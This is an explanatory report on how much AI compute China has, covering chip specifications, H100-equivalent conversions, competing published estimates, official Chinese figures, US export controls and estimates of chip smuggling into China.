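# China's AI compute and whether it could rival leading Western AI systems

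## What is AI compute, and how is a country's share of it measured?

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips to do the arithmetic that AI requires. Companies need it both to build a model and to run it whenever someone uses it. The United States and China are far ahead of other countries in AI, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted the advanced AI chips that China may buy. China now relies on chips that its own companies design, foreign chips imported legally or illegally, and foreign chips that its companies rent abroad. People disagree about whether these could support AI systems as strong as those of the leading Western laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the disagreement arises because people use "compute" to mean several different quantities.

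### Training and inference

An AI model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. Inference is running the trained model to answer a request or carry out a task.

During training, the developer divides the work among many chips. Each chip uses its portion to calculate how the parameters should change, then has to exchange results with other chips before the next step can begin. Training a frontier model (one among the most capable of its time) takes tens of thousands of chips, according to Venkat Somala's September 2026 report on the Chinese chip designer Huawei for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. At that scale, exchanging data takes up more of the time, and the arithmetic units sit idle until the data arrives. A run can last for weeks, so the chips need very fast links, and developers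 usually put them close together.

Inference is easier to spread across hardware than training. Each running copy of a model occupies a comparatively small group of chips, and copies serving different users don't need to exchange data, so a company can place them in many data centres and on chips of different makes. Each copy works in two stages. In prefill, the chips process the user's whole request, which takes a lot of arithmetic for every byte of data they move. In decode, they produce the answer piece by piece, and for each piece they must again read the model's parameters and a stored record of the conversation from memory, so this stage depends heavily on memory speed. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* likewise says that training requires enormous amounts of computation, while memory speed often limits inference.

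### The parts of an AI chip

The word "chip" usually refers to a package of several pieces of silicon. The processor, or logic die, does the arithmetic. Engineers measure its speed in FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A teraflops is a trillion FLOP per second, a petaflops is a thousand teraflops, and an exaflops is a thousand petaflops.

A chip's speed means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to hold each number. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says that, as a rule of thumb, halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. Developers have gone from 32 bits down to 8 or 4, with little room left to go lower. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which the company scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, has a speed of 1 petaflops at 8 bits and 2 petaflops at 4 bits. Quoting speeds at the lower precision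 can therefore make a country's total compute look larger.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor and is made by stacking memory dies. A base layer of silicon with dense wiring connects the stacks to the processor through thousands of short paths. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can pass between the two, measured in terabytes per second (TB/s). HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of it. None of them is Chinese, and China's producers are only beginning to expand.

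The speed of the links between chips also matters. Nvidia, the American company that designed about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025, connects 72 of its current chips in one rack, where each can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others. Each chip can send only 100 gigabytes per second outside the rack, and Nvidia relies on software to keep the heaviest traffic inside. Huawei's current system links 384 weaker chips at about 400 gigabytes per second each.

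Chips can rank differently on arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Huawei designed two versions of the Ascend 950 around the same processor. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists both at 1 petaflops for 8-bit arithmetic, but gives the 950PR a memory bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s and the 950DT 4.0 TB/s. The higher bandwidth makes the 950DT much better for decode. Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill, where slow memory matters least.

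Whether Huawei's 950DT outranks Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, depends on the measure. The H100 reaches 1,979 teraflops at 8 bits, almost twice the 950DT's speed. But SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 TB/s, somewhat less than Huawei lists for the 950DT.

### H100-equivalents

Adding up a country's chips requires a common unit, and most estimates use the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. For the Ascend 950DT:

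1,000 teraflops ÷ 1,979 teraflops ≈ 0.505

One 950DT therefore counts as about 0.5 H100e, and a million of them count as about 505,000 H100e. Epoch AI uses the H100 as its unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It compares chips at 8-bit precision because developers now widely use that precision for both training and inference.

The method works poorly for some chips. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, has no native support for the 8-bit format, so Somala compares it with the H100 at 16 bits, where the H100 reaches 989 teraflops. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate that draws on Epoch AI's data, converts 650,000 of these chips into 498,971 H100e, or about 0.77 each. The 910C therefore counts for more than its successor, the 950. The 950's considerably smaller processor dies help explain this. Huawei probably made them smaller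 so that fewer would be defective.

The table below shows arithmetic and bandwidth in comparable terms. The arithmetic ratios come from Epoch AI and ChinaTalk, the bandwidths come from Tom's Hardware and SemiAnalysis, and the last column is calculated by division. The B200 is an Nvidia chip that came out in late 2024.

| Chip | Arithmetic (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth | Bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
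| Nvidia B200 | about 2.5 | 8.0 TB/s | 2.4 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 3.35 TB/s | 1 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 3.2 TB/s | 0.96 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.51 | 4.0 TB/s | 1.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.51 | 1.6 TB/s | 0.48 |

H100e measures only a chip's peak arithmetic speed. It leaves out memory, the links between chips, software, and the share of peak speed that a chip reaches in real work, so Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy. The clearest example is the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It counts as only 0.15 H100e, but it has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference. ChinaTalk still uses H100e in the same article because it has no better measure.

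Software matters at least as much. Somala cites a SemiAnalysis test in which a rack of Nvidia chips produced 1,920 tokens (fragments of text) per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another, even though the hardware and its H100-equivalent (H100e) figure were the same.

Measuring in H100e can either overstate or understate China's compute. It probably overstates the performance of Huawei's Ascend chips, because Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's and Somala expects the chips to fall further short of their rated speed in practice. But it can also understate Huawei's output because it doesn't count memory bandwidth. Somala estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's in H100e but 3.2% measured by bandwidth. Huawei would be far behind Nvidia on either measure, but the choice of unit alone changes the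 estimate about threefold, which is a reason to treat any single percentage with care.

Epoch AI has begun to measure inference separately. Its Inference Performance Index of November 2026 accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. According to the listing in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the index shows that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

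### Stock, ownership, location and use

Even with the unit settled, a figure for "China's compute" can answer several different questions.

A country's share of AI compute can be measured by stock, which is all the capacity that exists on a given date, or by additions, which are what manufacturers deliver in a given year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which means that two-thirds of the capacity at the end of that year was less than a year old. New capacity in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024. With growth this fast, a country that falls behind in additions soon falls behind in stock, even if it started with more. The measured share also depends on when chips are counted. Epoch AI aims to count them on delivery, which can be weeks or months before a data centre switches them on, and it does not subtract chips that have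 worn out.

The company that uses AI chips may not own them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, renting most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the company that owns them. Its "China" category covers chips sold to private and state-owned companies based in mainland China. By this measure, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put China's share of world compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025. The figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Huawei is the only Chinese designer it covers, so it also omits chips from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others.

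Measuring by location gives a different share, because a Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia that a count of chips inside China will miss. Epoch AI's database of customs records and domestic production suggests that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, including what China made itself. ChinaTalk adds the chips that Chinese companies use remotely and estimates about an eighth of the world total. The 5%, the 10% and the eighth cover somewhat different periods, but they differ mainly because each counts different chips. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling also covers only hardware that physically entered China. Renting chips abroad was generally legal under the US rules in force when Epoch AI made that estimate in April 2026, before the remote-access rule of that November.

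Distance should matter little when Chinese companies train large models on chips abroad, provided one data centre holds enough chips for the job. Training is slowed by delay between the chips, and the distance from the data centre to the engineers in Beijing hardly affects it. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can train large models abroad, citing the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader who commented on the article raised a similar objection to this argument and suggested that limits on sending Chinese user data abroad are the likelier obstacle.

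A country's total compute also differs from the amount one developer can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI could use 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI together had about 6.1 million, less than a third of the world total of roughly 20 million. Much of the remainder serves other cloud customers or is used to select the advertisements and posts that people see online. Developers also use only part of their compute to build models. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training and the other half to inference. In 2024, most of its research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

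A Chinese developer would not necessarily be able to train what OpenAI trains, even though ChinaTalk's central estimate for China, 2.8 million H100e, is larger than OpenAI's 1.74 million. The Chinese total is spread across many companies, at least a dozen makes of chip and data centres in several countries. Most of it is already being used for something else or is located where no single developer can use it.

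### US chip controls from 2022 to 2025

US rules have restricted arithmetic speed, chip-to-chip links and memory at different times, and Nvidia has repeatedly redesigned its products to comply. The dates of these rules determine which foreign chips China could buy each year. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI give the following sequence.

- October 2022: The US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, with limits on arithmetic speed and on the speed of links. Nvidia could no longer sell its A100 there. It brought out the A800 and H800, which had roughly the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but slower links.
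- October 2023: The department extended the controls to the A800 and H800 and set much stricter limits on arithmetic. Nvidia then designed the H20, with weak arithmetic and fast memory.
- December 2024: The controls reached HBM itself. Chinese firms had already stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it, by Epoch AI's count.
- April 2025: The H20 came under control as well.
- Later in 2025: Washington partly loosened the rules. The Trump administration went on to allow sales of the H200, a successor to the H100 with more and faster memory, a decision that Stratechery's *AI Chips* welcomed as a return to longstanding US policy. In April 2026 Nvidia was still preparing the exports.

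The United States and several allies also control exports of chipmaking machines, especially the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. US rules have cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the world's leading AI chips, so Huawei has had to develop a separate manufacturing chain in China.

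## How much AI compute does China have?

At the start of 2026, China probably had chips equivalent to about 2 million H100e within its borders, and Chinese companies rented roughly another million abroad. By the autumn, the total had grown to perhaps 4.6 million or more. Outside researchers cannot count the chips directly, so they estimate the total from sales records, customs data, reports of smuggling and guesses about rented capacity. The Chinese government also publishes a total. Converted to H100e, it is close to what outside researchers had already estimated, although press reports presented it as a sign of an enormous hidden stock.

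### Counting the chips

ChinaTalk published the most complete count in April 2026. Its author, Aqib Zakaria, added up four ways in which Chinese companies obtain AI chips.

| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Foreign chips smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
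| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Zakaria trusts the figure for legal purchases most, because the sellers are listed companies that report their revenue and because Nvidia designed several chips only for China. About 1.5 million H20s make up nearly half of that figure. They count as only 224,000 H100e, which understates their value for inference.

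Huawei supplied more than three-quarters of the domestic compute, with about 1.25 million chips. Nine other designers add about 204,000 H100e between them. Chip counts are a poor guide to compute. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has sold about 470,000 chips, but they amount to only 70,500 H100e. Zakaria converts all the domestic chips to H100e at their rated speed, but considers it an open question whether they reach that speed.

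Most of the uncertainty in the total comes from the figures for smuggled and rented chips, which are based on simulations that use press reports and assumed ranges. ChinaTalk's overall range of 1.75 million to 4.8 million matches the result of adding the lower ends of the four estimates and then the upper ends. That range would be correct if all four estimates erred in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some cancel out and the true 90% range is narrower.

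The count leaves out chips from the smallest Chinese designers and any orders for Nvidia's H200 that were still awaiting approval. It also includes every chip as if it still worked, although some must have burned out. Zakaria says he is confident of the total only to within an order of magnitude.

### Counting the work

A day later ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by Nick Corvino, who asked how many chips China would need for the work that its AI systems do. He reached 2.8 million H100e as well, in five steps:

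1. Serving all of China's inference keeps about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock.
2. Chips in service are busy only about 55% of the time, so inference needs about 431,000 H100e (237,000 ÷ 0.55).
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year, where one H100e-hour is the work of one H100e for an hour. A training cluster that runs for four months a year at 80% utilisation offers 2,336 hours per chip, so training needs about 128,000 H100e.
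4. Together these make about 558,000 H100e, which is the smallest stock that could do the work.
5. Corvino assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are doing anything at a given moment. The others are in transit, in new clusters that are still starting up, or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

Many of the inputs are guesses. Business use is the largest item in the inference total, at 50,000 H100e. Corvino extrapolated American use from figures that OpenAI disclosed and assumed that Chinese companies use about 40% as much. He put surveillance, military-related and industrial AI at 45,000 H100e and says he is least confident in this number. Some 300 million casual chatbot users need only about 1,000 H100e. For training, he started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, raised it by half because he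 suspects Chinese companies underreport, and then assumed how many such runs 20 Chinese organisations carry out each year.

The two authors didn't share their results until both had finished, and ChinaTalk took the agreement as a sign that they might be on the right track, but it is weak evidence. Corvino's workload data support a figure of only 558,000. He then multiplies this by five, assuming a 20% utilisation rate that he based on conversations and the range others commonly propose. At 10% utilisation his total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. Almost any total Zakaria could plausibly have reached would fall between those two figures.

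The last step also appears to count idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 he divides by it already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips that are unused for eight months of the year. The number in use is 237,000 for inference plus a yearly average of about 34,000 for training. Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure. The workload method therefore supports a minimum of roughly half a million H100e, but we can't use it to determine whether the total is nearer 1.5 million or 3 million.

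### Why 5%, 10% and 15% are all in print

Published figures for China's share of world compute range from 5% to 15%, mostly because they count different chips. The table below adds ChinaTalk's categories one at a time and divides each running total by Epoch AI's estimate of the world total at the end of 2025, roughly 20 million H100e.

| Chips included | Running total (H100e) | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
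| Legal foreign purchases and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
| Plus chips from other Chinese designers | 1.37 million | 6.8% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9.1% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

The first row covers almost the same chips as Epoch AI's ownership estimate of just over 5%. *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts only chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI assigns these chips to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. ChinaTalk took its figures for legal purchases and for Huawei from Epoch AI, so the close match between the two estimates doesn't independently confirm either.

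Epoch AI published the 5% figure on 6 April 2026, noting that the share had been falling and that China's companies together owned less than any one of the top American cloud companies. The database changed twice that month. According to its changelog, Epoch AI (2026) first removed about 1 million H100e that it had counted twice in the world total, which raises a 5% share by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The second change, on 30 April, matters far more because it added smuggled Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates smuggled compute at 660,000 H100e through 2025, somewhat above ChinaTalk's figure, and describes this as roughly a third of China's total. The total would then be about 2 million H100e, or 10% of the world's.

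Epoch AI's database of customs records and domestic production, introduced in October 2026, also puts China's share at 10%, using a different method. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share since 2022 at 72%. The database doesn't count chips rented abroad toward China's share, but the customs records may include some smuggled chips. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

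The American share also seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, reports that the United States received 60% to 63% of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. These figures are consistent with Epoch AI's summary, which gives 72% for the whole period. Of the 20 million H100e in the world at the end of 2025, about 13 million were new that year. Epoch AI finds that new capacity doubles every nine months, which implies about 13 million more in the first half of 2026. Weighting the yearly shares by these amounts also gives 72%, although other combinations of yearly figures would give the same total.

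Banyan Hill also reports that China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power. The average chip elsewhere was therefore about twice as fast as the average chip in China.

The 15% figure is older and covers only large clusters of AI chips that researchers were able to identify. It comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that in April 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total performance in its dataset and China had 15%. The dataset's accuracy depends on how much public information there is about each country's clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's cluster data in its own charts, cautions that the Chinese numbers include only verified systems and are lower bounds. Later writers dropped the restriction to large clusters. For example, Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives roughly 15%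 as China's share of "global AI compute". More than a third of ChinaTalk's 14% is rented chips outside China, which a count by location assigns to other countries, so its closeness to the 15% is a coincidence.

China's share of the world's compute also depends on the date of the world total, even when the figure for China stays the same. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a total of just over 15 million in January 2026. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million for China would be 19% of that total.

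### Estimates for late 2026

Two newer estimates put the total well above 2.8 million. The first comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. According to a Russian-language summary, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the institute puts China's compute at 4.6 million H100e in 2026, rising to 8.8 million in 2027. The 2026 figure includes Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and about 1 million H100e rented abroad. The 2027 forecast assumes rented compute will nearly triple, to 2.8 million H100e. The institute made this forecast before the US government restricted such rentals in November 2026, so it is probably too high if officials enforce the new rule.

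The other estimate is in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026. ChinaTalk replaced its April calculation with a new model, in which rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute, down from more than a third. The article puts rented compute in large clusters at roughly 1.2 million H100e. If that is nearly all of the rented compute, China's total would be around 6 million H100e. ChinaTalk describes its numbers as illustrative, and some of the fall in the rented share may come from the change of model rather than from growth in chips inside China.

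Even 6 million H100e would not mean that China is catching up. If the world's new capacity kept growing at the pace Epoch AI measured, the world total reached about 42 million H100e by the end of September 2026. China's share, including rented chips, would then be 11% to 14%, no higher than ChinaTalk's figure for the start of the year.

Corvino also roughly estimated how much compute China might need by the end of 2026. If demand for inference doubled, his method gave about 5 million H100e, close to these newer estimates. If demand grew fivefold, as he says global AI use has been doing each year, China would need about 11 million, far more than any of the supply estimates for 2026. Either Chinese demand grew more slowly, or companies got more computing out of their existing chips than he assumed.

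### The Chinese government's figures

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology regularly announces the country's "intelligent computing power", its term for compute intended for AI. Vice-minister Xiong Jijun put it at 788 exaflops at the end of June 2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), a report from a computing power conference that August. Another vice-minister, Zhang Yunming, gave a figure of 1,590 exaflops for 2025, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). In April 2026 he announced 1,882 exaflops for the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). Two later figures appear in Xinhua's *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* (2026) and in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026).

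An H100 performs 989 teraflops at 16-bit precision. If the official totals use the same precision, the March 2026 figure converts as follows:

1,882 exaflops ÷ 989 teraflops ≈ 1.9 million H100e

| End of | Official total (exaflops) | H100e at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
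| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million |

The evidence for 16-bit precision is good, though partly indirect. Xinhua labels the June 2026 figure "FP16", the standard name for a 16-bit number format, and Tao gives the same label to the June 2025 figure. Xinhua also reports growth of 177% over the year, which matches the increase from 788 to 2,185, so the ministry evidently treats the two figures as comparable. The March 2026 figure falls between them in the same series. If the ministry had used 8-bit speeds in March, its total would equal only about 950,000 H100e, well below every outside estimate that includes smuggled chips.

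It is less clear which chips the ministry includes. The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, published earlier by CAICT, a think tank under the ministry, left out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, and counted only servers when it estimated general-purpose computing. If the ministry still uses a similar method, its AI total covers chips in mainland data centres, however they were obtained, and leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

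The official total should therefore be compared with the part of ChinaTalk's count that is physically in China, which is 1.82 million H100e. The official total was 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, which converts to 1.61 million H100e, and the March 2026 total converts to 1.90 million. On this conversion, the official figures support ChinaTalk's estimate. This agreement is stronger evidence than the agreement between ChinaTalk's two articles, because the ministry's figures don't depend on American sales data or guesses about utilisation.

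The official series doubled between June and December 2025, an oddly large increase of about 810,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's count for all the chips Chinese designers had ever sold was 904,000 H100e, and Nvidia's legal sales had stopped that spring. Data centres may have switched on chips bought earlier, or the ministry may have widened what it counts. Until the ministry explains the jump, the official growth rate is less reliable than the official total.

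Industry forecasts use the same unit as the official series but don't closely match it. The market research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur expected 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026, up 87.9% from 2025, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026 as AI*. This implies about 1,370 exaflops for 2025, some 14% below the ministry's figure. The ministry's total had already passed the 2026 forecast by September of that year. For 2030, IDC and Inspur project about 10,500 exaflops, equal to 10.6 million H100e, or about half the world's total at the end of 2025.

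### "Dark" compute and the TOP500

In April 2026 the *South China Morning Post* reported that China might have a "dark pool" of compute thousands of times larger than public reports suggested. The Star ran the same article as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). The article compared the ministry's figure of 1,882 exaflops, which Zhang had announced at a press conference, with about 0.3 exaflops, the combined speed of the Chinese machines on the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The smaller figure, described in the headline as "current estimates", was not an estimate of China's AI compute.

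The two numbers differ in precision and coverage. The TOP500 ranks machines by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. The ministry's total is based on 16-bit numbers, which chips process far faster. The article acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable and estimates the ministry's total at roughly 120 to 230 exaflops by the TOP500's standard. Adjusting for precision alone reduces the ratio from 6,000 to between about 400 and 700.

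The rest of the gap exists because the TOP500 lists only individual machines whose owners choose to submit results. Jack Dongarra, one of its founders, said in 2023 that China had stopped submitting details of its most advanced machines as tensions with the United States grew. Companies that rent out AI chips also have little reason to take part, in any country. The same comparison would therefore produce a "dark pool" in the United States too. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100e, or nearly 5,000 exaflops at 16 bits, which is about 2,700 times the listed speed of El Capitan, the American machine that led the ranking when the article appeared.

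China returned to the top of the list two months later, in June 2026, with LineShine (listed as LingKun), a 2.2-exaflop machine in Shenzhen (TOP500, 2026). If China's other entries stayed the same, this one submission cut the supposed ratio from 6,000 to under 900, even though the ministry's total had grown.

LineShine is the fastest machine on the TOP500 but a modest one for AI. It has 13.8 million cores in about 45,000 processors, each capable of 241 teraflops at 16-bit precision. Together they provide 10.9 exaflops, or about 11,000 H100e, which is around 0.5% of the ministry's total for the same month. Its general-purpose processors are good at the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific simulation, and training a frontier model takes several times as much compute as LineShine has. A country's position on the TOP500 depends on how many scientific supercomputers it builds and chooses to submit,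 so the ranking is almost useless as a measure of AI compute.

### How much is for training and how much for inference?

Only Corvino's estimate divides China's present AI compute as a whole between training and inference. Of the 558,000 H100e that he considers the minimum, 128,000 (23%) are for training and 431,000 (77%) for inference. He doesn't assign the other 2.2 million H100e in his final total to either use. The training figure also depends on how many large training runs Chinese developers carry out, which he has to guess because few of them publish such details.

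24 Chasa reports that Liu Wenqiang, deputy head of a Chinese research centre on the information industry, expects a similar proportion, with inference taking up 85% of the country's AI compute as it grows towards 10,000 exaflops in 2030. The same article reports that China has 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each, so at least half a million chips are in centres large enough for substantial training runs.

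ChinaTalk's November model estimates how much of China's compute could train advanced models, whatever it is used for today. It counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, including those abroad, and implies a total of about 3.6 million H100e. This is 28 times Corvino's figure for training. The two figures are compatible because most large clusters are used to serve users rather than for training, but they give very different impressions of China's capacity to train. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress puts the US advantage in training compute at roughly 16-fold. Epoch AI's shares imply that the gap in total compute since 2022 is about sevenfold.

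The table lists the main estimates. Shares marked with an asterisk are calculations from Epoch AI's world totals.

| Estimate | Date of data | China's compute (H100e) | Share of world | Main omissions or weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, by supply | Early 2026 | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) | 14%* | Worn-out chips, pending H200 orders, smallest Chinese designers |
| ChinaTalk, by workload | Early 2026 | 2.8 million (1.9 to 5.6 million) | 14%* | Rests on an assumed 20% utilisation |
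| Epoch AI, by owner | End of 2025 | about 1 million | just over 5% | Smuggled and rented chips, Chinese designers other than Huawei |
| Epoch AI, with smuggled chips | End of 2025 | about 2 million | 10%* | Rented chips |
| Epoch AI, from customs records | 2022 to mid-2026 | not given | about 10% | Rented chips |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Early 2025 | not given | 15% | Chips outside the large clusters it identified |
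| Chinese industry ministry | March 2026 | 1.9 million | not given | Probably rented chips; no breakdown by chip |
| Chinese industry ministry | September 2026 | 2.6 million | 6%* | Probably rented chips; no breakdown by chip |
| Institute for Progress, in ServerNews | Autumn 2026 | 4.6 million | 11%* | Known here from a press summary |
| ChinaTalk, new model | November 2026 | about 6 million, by implication | 14%* | Total inferred from the rented share |

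## How much of it comes from foreign chips?

About two-thirds of the compute available to Chinese companies in early 2026 came from foreign chips. In ChinaTalk's count, legal purchases, smuggling and renting together supplied 1.94 million of the 2.84 million H100e. Without the rented chips, which are in other countries, the foreign share falls to half. According to the Hindustan Times, the bank UBS estimates that Chinese chipmakers supplied 40% of the country's new AI processors in 2025, which leaves 60% for foreign companies. Many Chinese-designed chips also contain foreign memory, so these shares understate China's dependence on foreign suppliers.

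### Legal sales

China imported almost $18 billion of Nvidia H20s between 2024, when the chip came out, and April 2025, when Washington began requiring a licence for it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts these to about 220,000 H100e. Washington lifted the restriction in July 2025, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports, and sales did not resume.

The US has also opened the way for sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip. Its peak arithmetic speed equals the H100's, so it counts as 1 H100e, nearly seven times as much as an H20. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review.

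The Federal Register (2026) sets out the licences' conditions. A company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its users so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States. H200 sales also carry a 25% tariff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

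*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Nvidia was restarting H200 production for Chinese customers in March 2026. But the Chinese government wants its companies to buy domestic chips, and by early December it had effectively blocked H200 imports, according to the Hindustan Times. Tom's Hardware reports that the government made exceptions during 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of the country's largest technology companies. Both reports could be right if few of the permitted chips have arrived.

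Many H200s are reportedly stored in Hong Kong. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if Nvidia sold these chips under licence, only Beijing's policy now keeps them off the mainland. Beijing could let them in gradually to ease a shortage.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a reported cap of 75,000 H200 chips per customer. If ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent each bought the maximum, together they would get roughly 225,000 H100e. That is about as much as all the H20s ever sold to China, and about 5% of the 4.6 million H100e that the Institute for Progress estimates for China in 2026. Other companies could apply too, but legal sales on this scale would only modestly increase China's total.

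### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations, one of how many chips leave legitimate supply chains and one of how many chips traders sell inside China. Every smuggled chip must both leave the supply chain and reach a Chinese user, so the two calculations should give about the same answer.

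For the first calculation, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. They cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases make up nine-tenths of the total:

- Supermicro, an American server maker: US prosecutors allege that several of its employees diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100e. The indictment says that most of the servers went on to China, but it explicitly traces only $510 million worth there.
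- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore: By November 2025 it had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted, which would be about 111,000 H100e.

The Megaspeed figure is much weaker evidence than the Supermicro figure because it comes from a gap in an inventory, and a missing chip is not necessarily in China. Epoch AI's simulation allows that none of Megaspeed's chips may have gone there. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, examined Megaspeed's ownership and described the company as already under US scrutiny.

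Epoch AI then makes two adjustments. It assumes that about 80% of the alleged volume is real, and that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of all smuggling. A simplified version of the calculation is:

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100e

Epoch AI's own median from this method is lower, about 530,000, partly because it makes further deductions for doubtful cases such as Megaspeed. The assumed detection rate matters most. At 80%, the simplified calculation gives 282,000 H100e, and at 10%, about 2.3 million. Epoch AI considers this whole range plausible, although one footnote gives 60% as the upper limit. Epoch AI bases the 25% rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Drug smuggling has a lower detection rate, but it thinks fraud is the better comparison because catching one repeat offender can expose years of earlier sales.

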